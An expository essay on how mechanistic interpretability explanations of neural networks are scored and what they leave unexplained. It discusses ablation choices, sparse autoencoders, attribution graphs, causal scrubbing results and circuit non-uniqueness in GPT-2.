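# What Interpretability Explanations of Neural Networks Leave Unexplained

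## What an explanation of a neural network claims, and how the part left over is measured

Research in mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output by describing the parts inside it. Training sets the billions of numbers that define a modern language model, and no engineer decides what any one of them is for. Researchers therefore pick out some parts of the trained network, describe what each does, and test whether the description accounts for what the network does as a whole.

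The residue of an explanation is the part of a network's behavior or internal activity that the explanation does not account for. Researchers usually report its size as a percentage, but these are percentages of different things, so they can't all be read on one scale. For example, one recently published dictionary of features leaves a residue of 10%, 27% or 38%, depending on the measure.

### Activations, features and superposition

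A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Most language models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process information within one position, using simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and turns the logits into probabilities.

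An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer for one token. Anyone who can run the network can record its activations, but the individual numbers rarely mean much on their own, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. They usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space, and the more strongly the property is present, the further the activation extends in that direction.

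The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this idea: every activation is a sum of feature directions, with only a few features active at a time. In symbols, an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers in it is approximately

$$x \approx x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\, d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active that feature is (mostly zero), and $x_0$ is a constant offset. The number of features $M$ can be much larger than $n$. Superposition is the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, so once there are more features than that, reading off one of them also picks up a little of the others. Researchers call this interference. It does little harm as long as few features are active together.

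Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, discuss the smallest possible case, in which a layer stores two features in a single dimension, one as a positive number and the other as a negative number. If the two features almost never occur together, a decoder that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero (a ReLU, a common operation in neural networks) recovers the first feature almost perfectly, and a mirrored decoder recovers the second. A linear decoder, which can only multiply and add, leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained. The stored number is the same in both cases, so how much a researcher fails to explain can depend on the reading method as well as on the network.

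The hypothesis may also hold for only part of what a network represents. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) lists known exceptions, including circular representations, which no single direction captures, in the language models Mistral and Llama. It also cites the argument that the evidence supports only a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features are linear and others are not. If so, a method that assumes every feature is a direction would always leave some of what the network represents unexplained.

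### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers believe produces a particular behavior. They treat the network as a graph. Its nodes are components such as MLP layers and attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer), and its edges carry one component's output to another. The most studied circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model predicts "Mary". The circuit for this behavior consists of a few of the model's attention heads and the connections between them.

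Naming a circuit also implies a claim about everything outside it. If those heads produce the behavior, the rest of the network could change and the model would still prefer Mary to John. Researchers test such claims by ablation, which means replacing a part's output with something else and checking how the model's predictions change. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the part's average output over some set of inputs, and resample ablation with the part's output on a different input.

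Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that these replacements delete different information. Every prompt in the John-and-Mary test set calls for a name. Substituting an average over that set, or a value from another prompt in it, therefore removes only the information about which name comes next, while substituting zeros also removes the information that a name comes next. A circuit tested by zero ablation has to include the components that make the model output a name at all, whereas a circuit tested by mean ablation does not. Researchers can also ablate either a whole node, which disturbs everything downstream of it, or a single edge, which disturbs one connection.

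Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022), in *Causal scrubbing*, argue for resampling, which replaces a module's output with its output on another input. Zeros and averages can put the network into states it never reaches in normal use, where training has not constrained its behavior. Their example, which they admit is somewhat unrealistic, is a model that normally relies on modules 1 and 2 but falls back on module 3 when module 2 outputs nothing. Zeroing module 2 triggers the fallback, so performance holds up and module 2 appears unused. With resampling, the fallback stays off and performance drops, correctly showing that the model relies on module 2. This is a good reason to distrust zeros as a default, but it does not settle which information an explanation should cover. On that point, Miller and colleagues seem to be right that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the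 task, so a circuit is not fully specified until its discoverers report what they put in place of the parts they removed.

Causal scrubbing is a stricter version of the same test. It resamples every activation that should be replaceable if the explanation is correct, then measures how much of the model's performance remains. Parts that are irrelevant under the explanation can take their values from any input. Suppose researchers claim that a head encodes only whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Swapping that head's output between any two sentences with plural subjects should then not reduce performance. If the claim is too coarse because the head also encodes, say, whether the subject is a person, the swaps destroy information the model was using and performance falls.

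An explanation can pass all of these tests and still be worthless. A network offered as its own circuit leaves no residue, and neither does a lookup table listing the output for every input. Chan and colleagues say explicitly that causal scrubbing would not reject such a table, because it tests whether an explanation is faithful, not whether it is enlightening. A residue is therefore informative only when considered together with the size of the explanation that left it.

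### Sparse autoencoders

Circuits built from whole heads and layers are coarse, because each head does many unrelated jobs. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find finer units. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature used by the network being studied. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each place in that network they want to study.

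Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard form. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of $M$ latent values:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ scores how well $x$ matches each latent, the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ raise or lower the bar for each one, and the ReLU sets every negative result to zero, which switches that latent off. A decoder then adds up the directions of the latents that remain on:

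$$\mathrm{SAE}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions, and the formula has the same shape as the linear representation hypothesis. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimize

$$\lVert x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_1 .$$

The squared term penalizes bad reconstructions. The other term, the sum of the latent values, penalizes the use of many latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Researchers report the resulting sparsity as $L_0$, the average number of active latents per token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents for each token, so $L_0$ is $k$.

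The residue of an SAE is whatever the decoder fails to rebuild:

$$e = x - \mathrm{SAE}(x).$$

The part left over from each activation is a vector, which researchers can study like any other. They often call it dark matter. That term first meant features too rare for a dictionary to find, and later also came to mean an SAE's whole reconstruction error, whatever the cause.

Some of $e$ comes from the SAE's training objective and not from the network. Suppose an SAE has a single latent, the true value to reconstruct is 1, and $\lambda = 1$. The SAE then minimizes $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is smallest at $f = \tfrac12$. The reconstruction is half as large as it should be, even though the latent points in exactly the right direction. This effect is called shrinkage.

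Sparsity matters because an SAE with as many active latents as the activation has dimensions can rebuild any activation perfectly. Even extreme sparsity is not enough by itself. An infinitely wide dictionary could act as a lookup table, with a latent at every point in the space. Gao and colleagues note that it could rebuild every activation using one latent at a time but would reveal nothing about the structure of the space.

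### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what an activation contains but not how the network computed it. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary trained to imitate an MLP layer by predicting the layer's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. Researchers can replace the MLP layers with such a dictionary and trace how the latents affect one another.

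In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic built this into a method for single prompts. The method produces an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the latents active on it, the output logits and the error nodes. Each edge gives the direct linear effect of one node on another. An error node represents whatever the dictionary failed to reproduce at one layer and one token position. With the error nodes included, the graph's numbers add up to exactly the original model's output. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so a researcher cannot trace a chain of causes back past one.

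The method also copies the original model's attention patterns and treats them as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but does not show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting step. This omission is part of the residue, but it creates no error node and the scores for attribution graphs do not count it.

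### Loss recovered

A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of text. Lower is better. Loss recovered is the share of the gap between an ablated model's loss and the full model's loss that an explanation closes:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{explanation}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{full}}} .$$

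For an SAE, $L_{\text{explanation}}$ is the loss when researchers feed $\mathrm{SAE}(x)$ into the rest of the model in place of $x$. For a circuit, it is the loss when they ablate everything outside the circuit. The denominator is the increase in loss caused by an ablation the researchers chose.

Some invented numbers show how much hangs on that choice. Suppose the full model has a loss of 3.0, and the loss is 3.4 with the explanation substituted for part of it. When the researchers ablate that part by inserting its mean output, the loss is 5.0. Then

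$$\frac{5.0 - 3.4}{5.0 - 3.0} = \frac{1.6}{2.0} = 80\% ,$$

and the residue is 20%. Now suppose they switch to zero ablation, which does more damage, and the ablated loss is 9.0. The explanation is the same and still gives a loss of 3.4, but its score is

$$\frac{9.0 - 3.4}{9.0 - 3.0} = \frac{5.6}{6.0} \approx 93\% .$$

The residue has fallen from 20% to about 7%, although nobody has learned anything new about the network. An ablated loss of 23 would bring the score to 98%. In every case, the explanation adds the same 0.4 to the loss. With natural logarithms, this means the model gives the correct token, on geometric average, about two thirds of the probability it gave before.

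Something close to the extreme case occurs in practice when the baseline zeroes the entire residual stream. This damages a language model so badly that, as Gao and colleagues warn, even a poor reconstruction scores high. Their largest dictionary for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this formula, but the resulting loss was only as good as that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. They prefer to report the compute figure. Others have kept the ratio but changed the baseline. Shi and colleagues find that some dictionary evaluations use zero ablation and others use mean ablation, so two scores with the same name may have different denominators.

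For causal scrubbing, Chan and colleagues replace $L_{\text{ablated}}$ with another baseline, the full model's loss after shuffling the correct answers. Each prediction is then scored against the answer to a different question. This loss is higher than an uninformed but cautious guess would give, because the model's confident predictions are now wrong. Chan and colleagues say the resulting percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction and use it to help compare losses, which seems the right way to treat all of these measures.

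The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured a loss recovered above 100% at one attention layer of Gemma-7B, a language model from Google. Their text differed from the text Google had trained the model on, and on their text, replacing the layer's activation with its mean improved the model's predictions. When this happens, an explanation that loses information can also give better predictions than the original activation.

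For tasks with one right and one wrong answer, such as Mary against John, researchers often compare logits instead of losses:

$$\text{logit difference recovered} = \frac{\text{logit}_{\text{right}} - \text{logit}_{\text{wrong}} \ \text{(circuit alone)}}{\text{logit}_{\text{right}} - \text{logit}_{\text{wrong}} \ \text{(full model)}} .$$

Here the denominator is the full model's own preference for the right answer. The ablation affects only the numerator, by determining what the circuit alone can do. The order of averaging also matters. In an invented example with two prompts, the full model's differences are 4.0 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the per-prompt percentages also gave substantially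 higher scores than dividing the averages for the John-and-Mary circuit.

### Variance, paths and prompts

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) leaves the model's output aside and looks at the activations themselves. It is a dictionary's squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2} ,$$

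where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. The denominator is the error of a dictionary that ignored its input and always returned the mean, so an FVU of 1 is no better than that and an FVU of 0 is perfect. For a transcoder, the MLP layer's output takes the place of $x$ and the transcoder's imitation takes the place of $\mathrm{SAE}(x)$.

Attribution graphs have two scores of their own. Ameisen and colleagues introduced them, and Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out the formulas. Researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry $A_{v,u}$ is the share of node $v$'s direct input that comes from node $u$. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the weight of the path, and

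$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the weights of all paths between each pair of nodes. Every path traced back from the output $t$ ends either at a token of the prompt or at an error node, because nothing else lacks inputs. The two kinds of ending divide the total influence between them. The replacement score is the prompt's share:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{prompt tokens}} B_{t,e} .$$

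This measure is the fraction of all weighted influence reaching the output that travels along explained paths, meaning paths with no error nodes. The total influence is already scaled to 1.

The completeness score is more lenient. Let $c_v$ be the share of node $v$'s direct input that comes from anything other than an error node. Then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, c_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}} ,$$

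where the sums run over the latents and the output itself, which has a weight of 1. The denominator is the total influence of those nodes on the output, so the score is an average in which influential nodes count for more.

A small invented graph shows how far apart the completeness and replacement scores can be. A token feeds one latent, that latent feeds another, and the second feeds the output. At each of the three steps, 80% of the input comes along this chain and 20% comes from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80, since every node is 80% explained. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8$, or about 0.51. Doubling the length of the chain lowers the replacement score to 0.26 and leaves completeness at 0.80. A method that produces shorter chains therefore gets a better replacement score even if it explains each step no better. Cross-layer transcoders shorten chains,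 but Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model really repeats a computation over many layers, a graph that collapses the repetition misdescribes it.

Both scores also ignore signs. An edge that suppresses the final answer counts for as much as one that promotes it.

The last measure is a count. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released the year before, and asked of each prompt whether the graph had taught them something satisfying:

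$$\text{satisfying share} = \frac{\text{prompts judged satisfying}}{\text{prompts tried}} .$$

The researchers estimated that they got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but called the share difficult to quantify precisely. They chose the prompts themselves, so the prompts are not a random sample of what people ask a language model, and they used their own judgment to decide which results were satisfying. They add that even in the successful cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so a success rate of 100% would still leave much of the model unexplained.

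### What a 20% residue means on each measure

Because the denominators differ, the same figure makes a different claim each time:

| Measure | A residue of 20% means that... |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | substituting the explanation does one fifth of the damage that the chosen ablation does |
| FVU | the squared error is one fifth of the error from always guessing the mean activation |
| Replacement score | one fifth of the weighted influence on the output starts at error nodes |
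| Completeness score | nodes get one fifth of their direct input from error nodes, on an average weighted by influence |
| Satisfying share | researchers found the graph unsatisfying on one prompt in five |

The evidence is against even a rough conversion between these measures. The dictionary with three residues, which Zhuo and colleagues trained for the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, had an FVU of 27%, a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902. A fixed conversion would rank dictionaries in the same order on every measure, but in this study the order changed. Of the four dictionaries they compared, the one with the worst FVU, 32%, had the second-best replacement score. They attribute this to its larger number of active latents, 452 per token against 360 for the dictionary with the best score, which gives influence more routes around the error nodes.

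More fundamentally, FVU can fail to track the model's behavior because it weights each direction in activation space by how much the activations vary along it, and the later layers may be unaffected by most of that variation. Shi and colleagues report a case from Braun and colleagues in which resampling the direction of greatest variance at one site, after the first token position, had no functional effect. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for that direction, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two. An SAE could improve its FVU considerably by reconstructing such a direction more accurately, without changing the model's behavior.

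Conversely, an explanation can leave out little of the variance and still miss much of the behavior. In a more recent experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, described in the same survey, researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a small component, built from directions to which the model's output is sensitive, and a remainder. The small component held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. Replacing it with the corresponding component of a second concept put that concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while replacing the remainder did so in 5%. An explanation that missed only the small component would have an FVU of about 7% on these vectors but would miss most of what mattered for the task. The result concerns a selected set of vectors, and Shi and colleagues found no replication of it.

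### Computational irreducibility and three views of the residue

A residue might also exist because no short explanation is possible. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no route to its outcome is much shorter than running it. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a million is reducible, because the formula $n(n+1)/2$ replaces a million additions with three operations. An irreducible process has no such formula, so finding its millionth step takes roughly a million steps of work, even if its rules are simple, deterministic and fully known. If part of a neural network's computation were irreducible, any account that predicted its results as well as the network does would be about as long as the computation itself. Gao and colleagues use "irreducible loss" in a different sense in their equations for how SAE error falls as dictionaries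 grow. Their term is a constant fitted to the results of one method, and a different method might get below it.

There are three main views of why the residue exists. The first is that current methods are immature, and better ones will explain most of what they miss. The second is that the network holds a great many real but rare details, each of which has an explanation, and no dictionary of practical size can cover them all. The third is that part of the computation is irreducible, meaning that no account of it much shorter than the network exists.

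## How much behavior circuit explanations recover

Knowing how large the residue is in practice helps in weighing these three views. Redwood Research, the AI safety group that developed causal scrubbing, published detailed measurements for two small transformers in 2022. Its researchers made their existing explanations precise enough to test and recovered between 35% and 93% of the loss. One of the researchers later had serious doubts about what those percentages meant.

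### Causal scrubbing step by step

One of the two networks classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if every opening parenthesis has its own closing parenthesis later in the string and no closing parenthesis is left over, so `(())` is balanced and `())(()` is not. The network has three layers with two attention heads each. Researchers name heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer.

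The researchers thought that the network runs two tests and answers "balanced" only if the string passes both. A string passes the count test if it starts with an opening parenthesis and has equally many of each kind. It passes the horizon test if, reading from right to left, opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones. Causal scrubbing turns this idea into an experiment:

1. The researchers write the hypothesis as a graph. Here, one node for each test feeds a node for the final answer.
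2. They match the nodes to parts of the network. They assigned the count test to heads 1.0 and 2.0, and the horizon test to head 2.1.
3. They rewrite the network as a tree, duplicating any part whose output goes to several places. Each path from input to output can then receive its own string.
4. They pick a reference string and draw a random string for each path. A string that goes to a matched part must get the same result as the reference on that part's test. Everything outside the hypothesis can get any string at all.
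5. They run the tree, score its output against the correct answer for the reference string, and average the loss over many repetitions.

If the reference is `(())`, which passes both tests, the count heads might receive `())(()`, which passes the count test but fails the horizon test. The horizon head might receive `())`, which passes the horizon test but has too many closing parentheses. Both strings are unbalanced, but if the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "balanced".

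### How 72% can be worse than guessing

The researchers ran these tests on random strings, 26% of them balanced, on which the network was almost always right. The first version of their explanation left out the check on the opening parenthesis and recovered 88% of the loss. Adding the check raised this to 93%. They point out that they could not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing, because a wrong feature that is highly correlated with the right one scores nearly as well.

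More specific claims scored lower. When they added the claim that the count heads get their information from head 0.0 at the first parenthesis, the score fell back to 88%. As a control, they fed head 0.0 a random string, and the score was still 84%, so only four of the 88 points depended on what that head computed. Their final experiment tested more detailed claims about how the network represents information, and the score was 72%.

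That 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22. A program that ignores the string and always gives a 26% chance of "balanced" has a loss of only 0.573. The score looks respectable because of where the scale starts:

| What produces the answers | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The full network | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Both tests, in full | about 0.30 | 93% |
| Both tests, without the check on the opening parenthesis | about 0.53 | 88% |
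| A constant guess of 26% | 0.573 | 87% |
| The final, detailed hypothesis | 1.22 | 72% |
| The full network, scored against shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% |

With the answers shuffled, the network is wrong 39% of the time, and on those strings it typically gives the correct answer a probability of about 1 in 60,000. A constant guess therefore gets 87% of the way from the zero point to a perfect score.

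Redwood's researchers conceded that they should have included this comparison, but they still considered the 72% meaningful. The scrubbed network stays very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. They expected that rescaling its confidence would make it much better than a constant guess. This is plausible, because the loss depends on both how often the network is wrong and how confident it is, but they didn't report testing it. Without that test, the 72% doesn't show that the detailed hypothesis is useful for predicting the network's answers.

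### Induction heads in a two-layer model

The other network is a small language model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. Two heads in its second layer look like induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If the text has mentioned "Dursley" and now reads "Mrs. Durs", an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and predicts it again.

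An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier positions. The better the match, the more of the earlier position's value vector it copies. On the standard account of induction, a first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "ley" also records that "urs" came before it. The induction head's keys come from this record, while its queries and values come directly from the tokens.

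The researchers measured loss on predictions after tokens for which induction is especially useful. Feeding the induction heads unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and they reported how much of that increase of 0.053 each hypothesis undid. They scrubbed the queries, keys and values separately and then together:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
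| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Plus the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Plus the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Plus three first-layer heads in simplified form | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The additions are fairly ordinary. First-layer heads often attend to the current token and change its representation in a predictable way that the induction heads can use. Induction heads may also match several tokens in a row, such as both "D" and "urs". Finally, three first-layer heads mostly attend to copies of the current token, so the researchers replaced them with heads that always attend to the current token. According to the published summary, the more general account recovers 89%, slightly more than the 86% in this last experiment. Leaving the three heads and the previous-token head untouched recovered 91%, but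 is a less specific explanation.

In every version, the score for all three parts together is close to the product of the separate scores. For the standard account, 51% × 79% × 90% is 36%, and the measured score was 35%. Gaps in different parts of an explanation therefore compounded, which is a problem for joining many partial explanations into a large one. However, when the researchers looked for what the standard account missed in this model, they found a fairly short description of most of it. That fits the view that the methods are immature, or that there are many real details, better than the view that what remains unexplained has no short description.

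### Shlegeris's doubts about the percentages

Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, later wrote that his biggest regret about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret its numbers. His new position was "I don't really know what those numbers mean." If the result had been something like 95%, he would have been inclined to call the explanations basically correct. Given the actual results, he thought they might be good enough for aligning AI systems or too incomplete to be useful.

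He describes the results for the induction and parenthesis explanations as "numbers like 20% and 50%", well below the published scores. The 20% probably refers to a stricter hypothesis about induction. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue between researchers, one participant guesses that replacing induction heads with code for exact induction would recover 10–20% of the loss, and another replies that this fits the causal scrubbing results. The published 35% is for a looser hypothesis, which specifies what information reaches the heads but not what they do with it.

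The 50% figure is harder to explain, and Shlegeris does not say how he arrived at it. He may have used a different baseline. If 0% is set at the constant guess instead of the shuffled answers, the best parenthesis hypothesis drops from 93% to about 47%. Or he may just have been citing rough numbers from memory.

He proposed judging explanations by whether they help people do things, such as construct inputs that make the model fail. Researchers could still use percentages to guide their search for explanations, but they would judge the results by success on such tasks. This seems to me the right method, and the best-known circuit in a language model offers an early example.

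### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied the John-and-Mary task, in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. The circuit it describes has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that John appears twice. Others use this information to steer attention away from John, and a group of "name movers" then copies the remaining name, Mary, to the output.

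The full model prefers the right name by an average logit difference of 3.56. Mean-ablating every attention head outside the circuit lowers the difference by 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of it and misses 13%. But Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers in place for this test. When they removed every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The explanation doesn't describe what those layers contribute, and the 13% doesn't include it.

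They also recognized that a faithful circuit can be badly incomplete. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, and either one is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. To catch such cases, they removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compared how well each still performed. If the model performs much better than the circuit, it contains relevant components that the explanation leaves out.

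When the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, the logit differences of the two stayed close for random sets of heads and for whole groups such as the name movers. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves 13% of the logit difference unexplained in the intact model, and up to 87% after the most damaging removal. A circuit with fewer heads was about as faithful, and the search found similarly large gaps in it.

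The circuit did pass a version of Shlegeris's practical test. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the other name as well. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence repeating John had no such effect. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit, so the result is modest evidence that the explanation is useful.

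### The copy-suppression head

Researchers can also try to explain a single head on ordinary text, rather than a whole behavior on one kind of sentence. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) did this for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of two heads that Wang and colleagues had found lowering the correct name's logit. When the prompt is "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's logit, leaving more probability for "war".

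To test this account, the researchers kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the logit of the token it attends to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They replaced everything else with averages and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. By this measure, the account explained 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output, where mean-ablating that effect counts as explaining 0%.

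This figure is less impressive than it sounds. The same procedure explained more than 50% for many other heads in the last layers, so 50% may be a fairer baseline than zero. The test also takes the head's attention from the original model, and McDougall and colleagues say they do not explain exactly when or how strongly the head acts.

When they tried to derive the attention from the model's current predictions alone, the score fell to 25%. They raised it to 61% by including related words, such as plurals, and by fitting two numbers for every token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 in total. In the dialogue mentioned above, Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, puts the more specific explanation at 30–40%. By all these figures, researchers know what the head does much better than what triggers it.

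Some of the gap may come from the test. McDougall and colleagues looked at the 57 worst failures among 6,000 cases and found that in 39 of them the head attended most to a capitalized word. They suspect these are cases of copy suppression that their procedure failed to recognize, although they also think the head has other important functions.

### Self-repair

Ablation scores can mislead, because removing a part does not always show what it was doing. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the heads that write the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Copy suppression accounts for some of this self-repair. Once the name movers stop predicting Mary, head 10.7 and a similar head have less to suppress, so they stop lowering the logit for her name. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to those two heads.

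Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on general text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit after ablating the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models of various sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

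Part of the repair is a side effect of normalization. Before computing its logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets stronger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of the repair. They illustrate the effect with one hand-picked head, on only the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. The effect appeared on 91% of those tokens when the head's output was replaced with a resampled one, 99% when it was replaced with an average, and all of them when it was replaced with zeros.

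Self-repair can hide part of what a circuit leaves unexplained. If other components compensate when a head is removed, the removal does little damage, and researchers may leave the head out of the circuit even though it is important in the intact model. There is no simple correction, because the amount of repair varies so much from token to token.

Nanda also argues in the dialogue that ablation can make the residue look too large. Any replacement pushes the model somewhat outside its normal range, which may account for some of the lost performance. Another participant objects that the loss may mean the explanation is wrong. As a compromise, Nanda suggests retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, or fitting a simple correction on top of it. That would help separate the two causes, though the retrained parts might learn to do what the explanation leaves out.

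### Errors that cancel and scores that depend on the ablation

An explanation that makes some predictions too good and others too bad can look accurate on average. McDougall and colleagues' account of the copy-suppression head explained 82% of the head's effect when increases and decreases in loss could offset each other, but 45% when both counted as errors.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the indirect-object circuit also matches the model on average but not on many single examples. The middle half of its scores on individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent.

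Redwood's researchers preferred averages because some of what a network does is noise, such as interference between features in superposition, and an explanation of why the network performs well need not predict each random error. A measure that counts every deviation would require an explanation even for the output of an untrained network. This argument is fair if the deviations are random, but the average score cannot show whether they are. For the copy-suppression head, the stricter score rose to 73% on the tokens where removing the head changed the loss most, so much of the shortfall comes from cases where the head has little effect on the loss.

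The choice of ablation can matter even more. Miller and colleagues varied the test for the indirect-object circuit and got scores above 100% and below 0%. Ablating individual connections gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads, and replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. The version of the test that best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, which specifies connections at particular token positions, gave a median score well above 100%. The original 87% is one of many scores the same circuit could have received. Comparing it with scores for other circuits is also risky, because the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed all used different procedures.

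### Different circuits with equally good scores

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of whether circuits found on one variant of the indirect-object task also work on others. Each circuit had 5% of GPT-2's connections. One automatic method found a circuit that scored only 0.07 on the two-person prompts used to find it, where a faithful circuit would score close to 1. On prompts with three people, it scored −0.62. A circuit found on prompts with filler text scored 0.33 on the two-person prompts, higher than the circuit found on those prompts. These results are for one method at one circuit size, but they show how far an automatically discovered circuit can fall short of the 87% for the handmade one.

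Other benchmarks give higher scores to small circuits that preserve performance. According to Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, MIB, a benchmark from 2025, does this and so rests on the assumption that better methods will converge on one essential core. To test that assumption, they searched for a circuit in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they set everything outside the circuit to zero and counted an answer as correct if the right name had a higher probability than the wrong one.

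Two circuits, one with 1,158 connections and the other with 1,289, both got every answer right but share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Across 20 searches, the circuits averaged over 99% accuracy and together used 7,382 connections, of which only 11 appeared in every circuit. Other discovery methods were also unstable. One produced different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it visited the heads, and another did so when they changed the names in the prompts.

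This complicates the idea of a residue. Each of the two circuits explains the behavior perfectly by this measure, yet almost all of the second lies in the part of the model excluded from the first explanation as irrelevant. A perfect score shows only that a circuit's parts are sufficient for the task under the chosen ablation, not that the rest of the model is unused.

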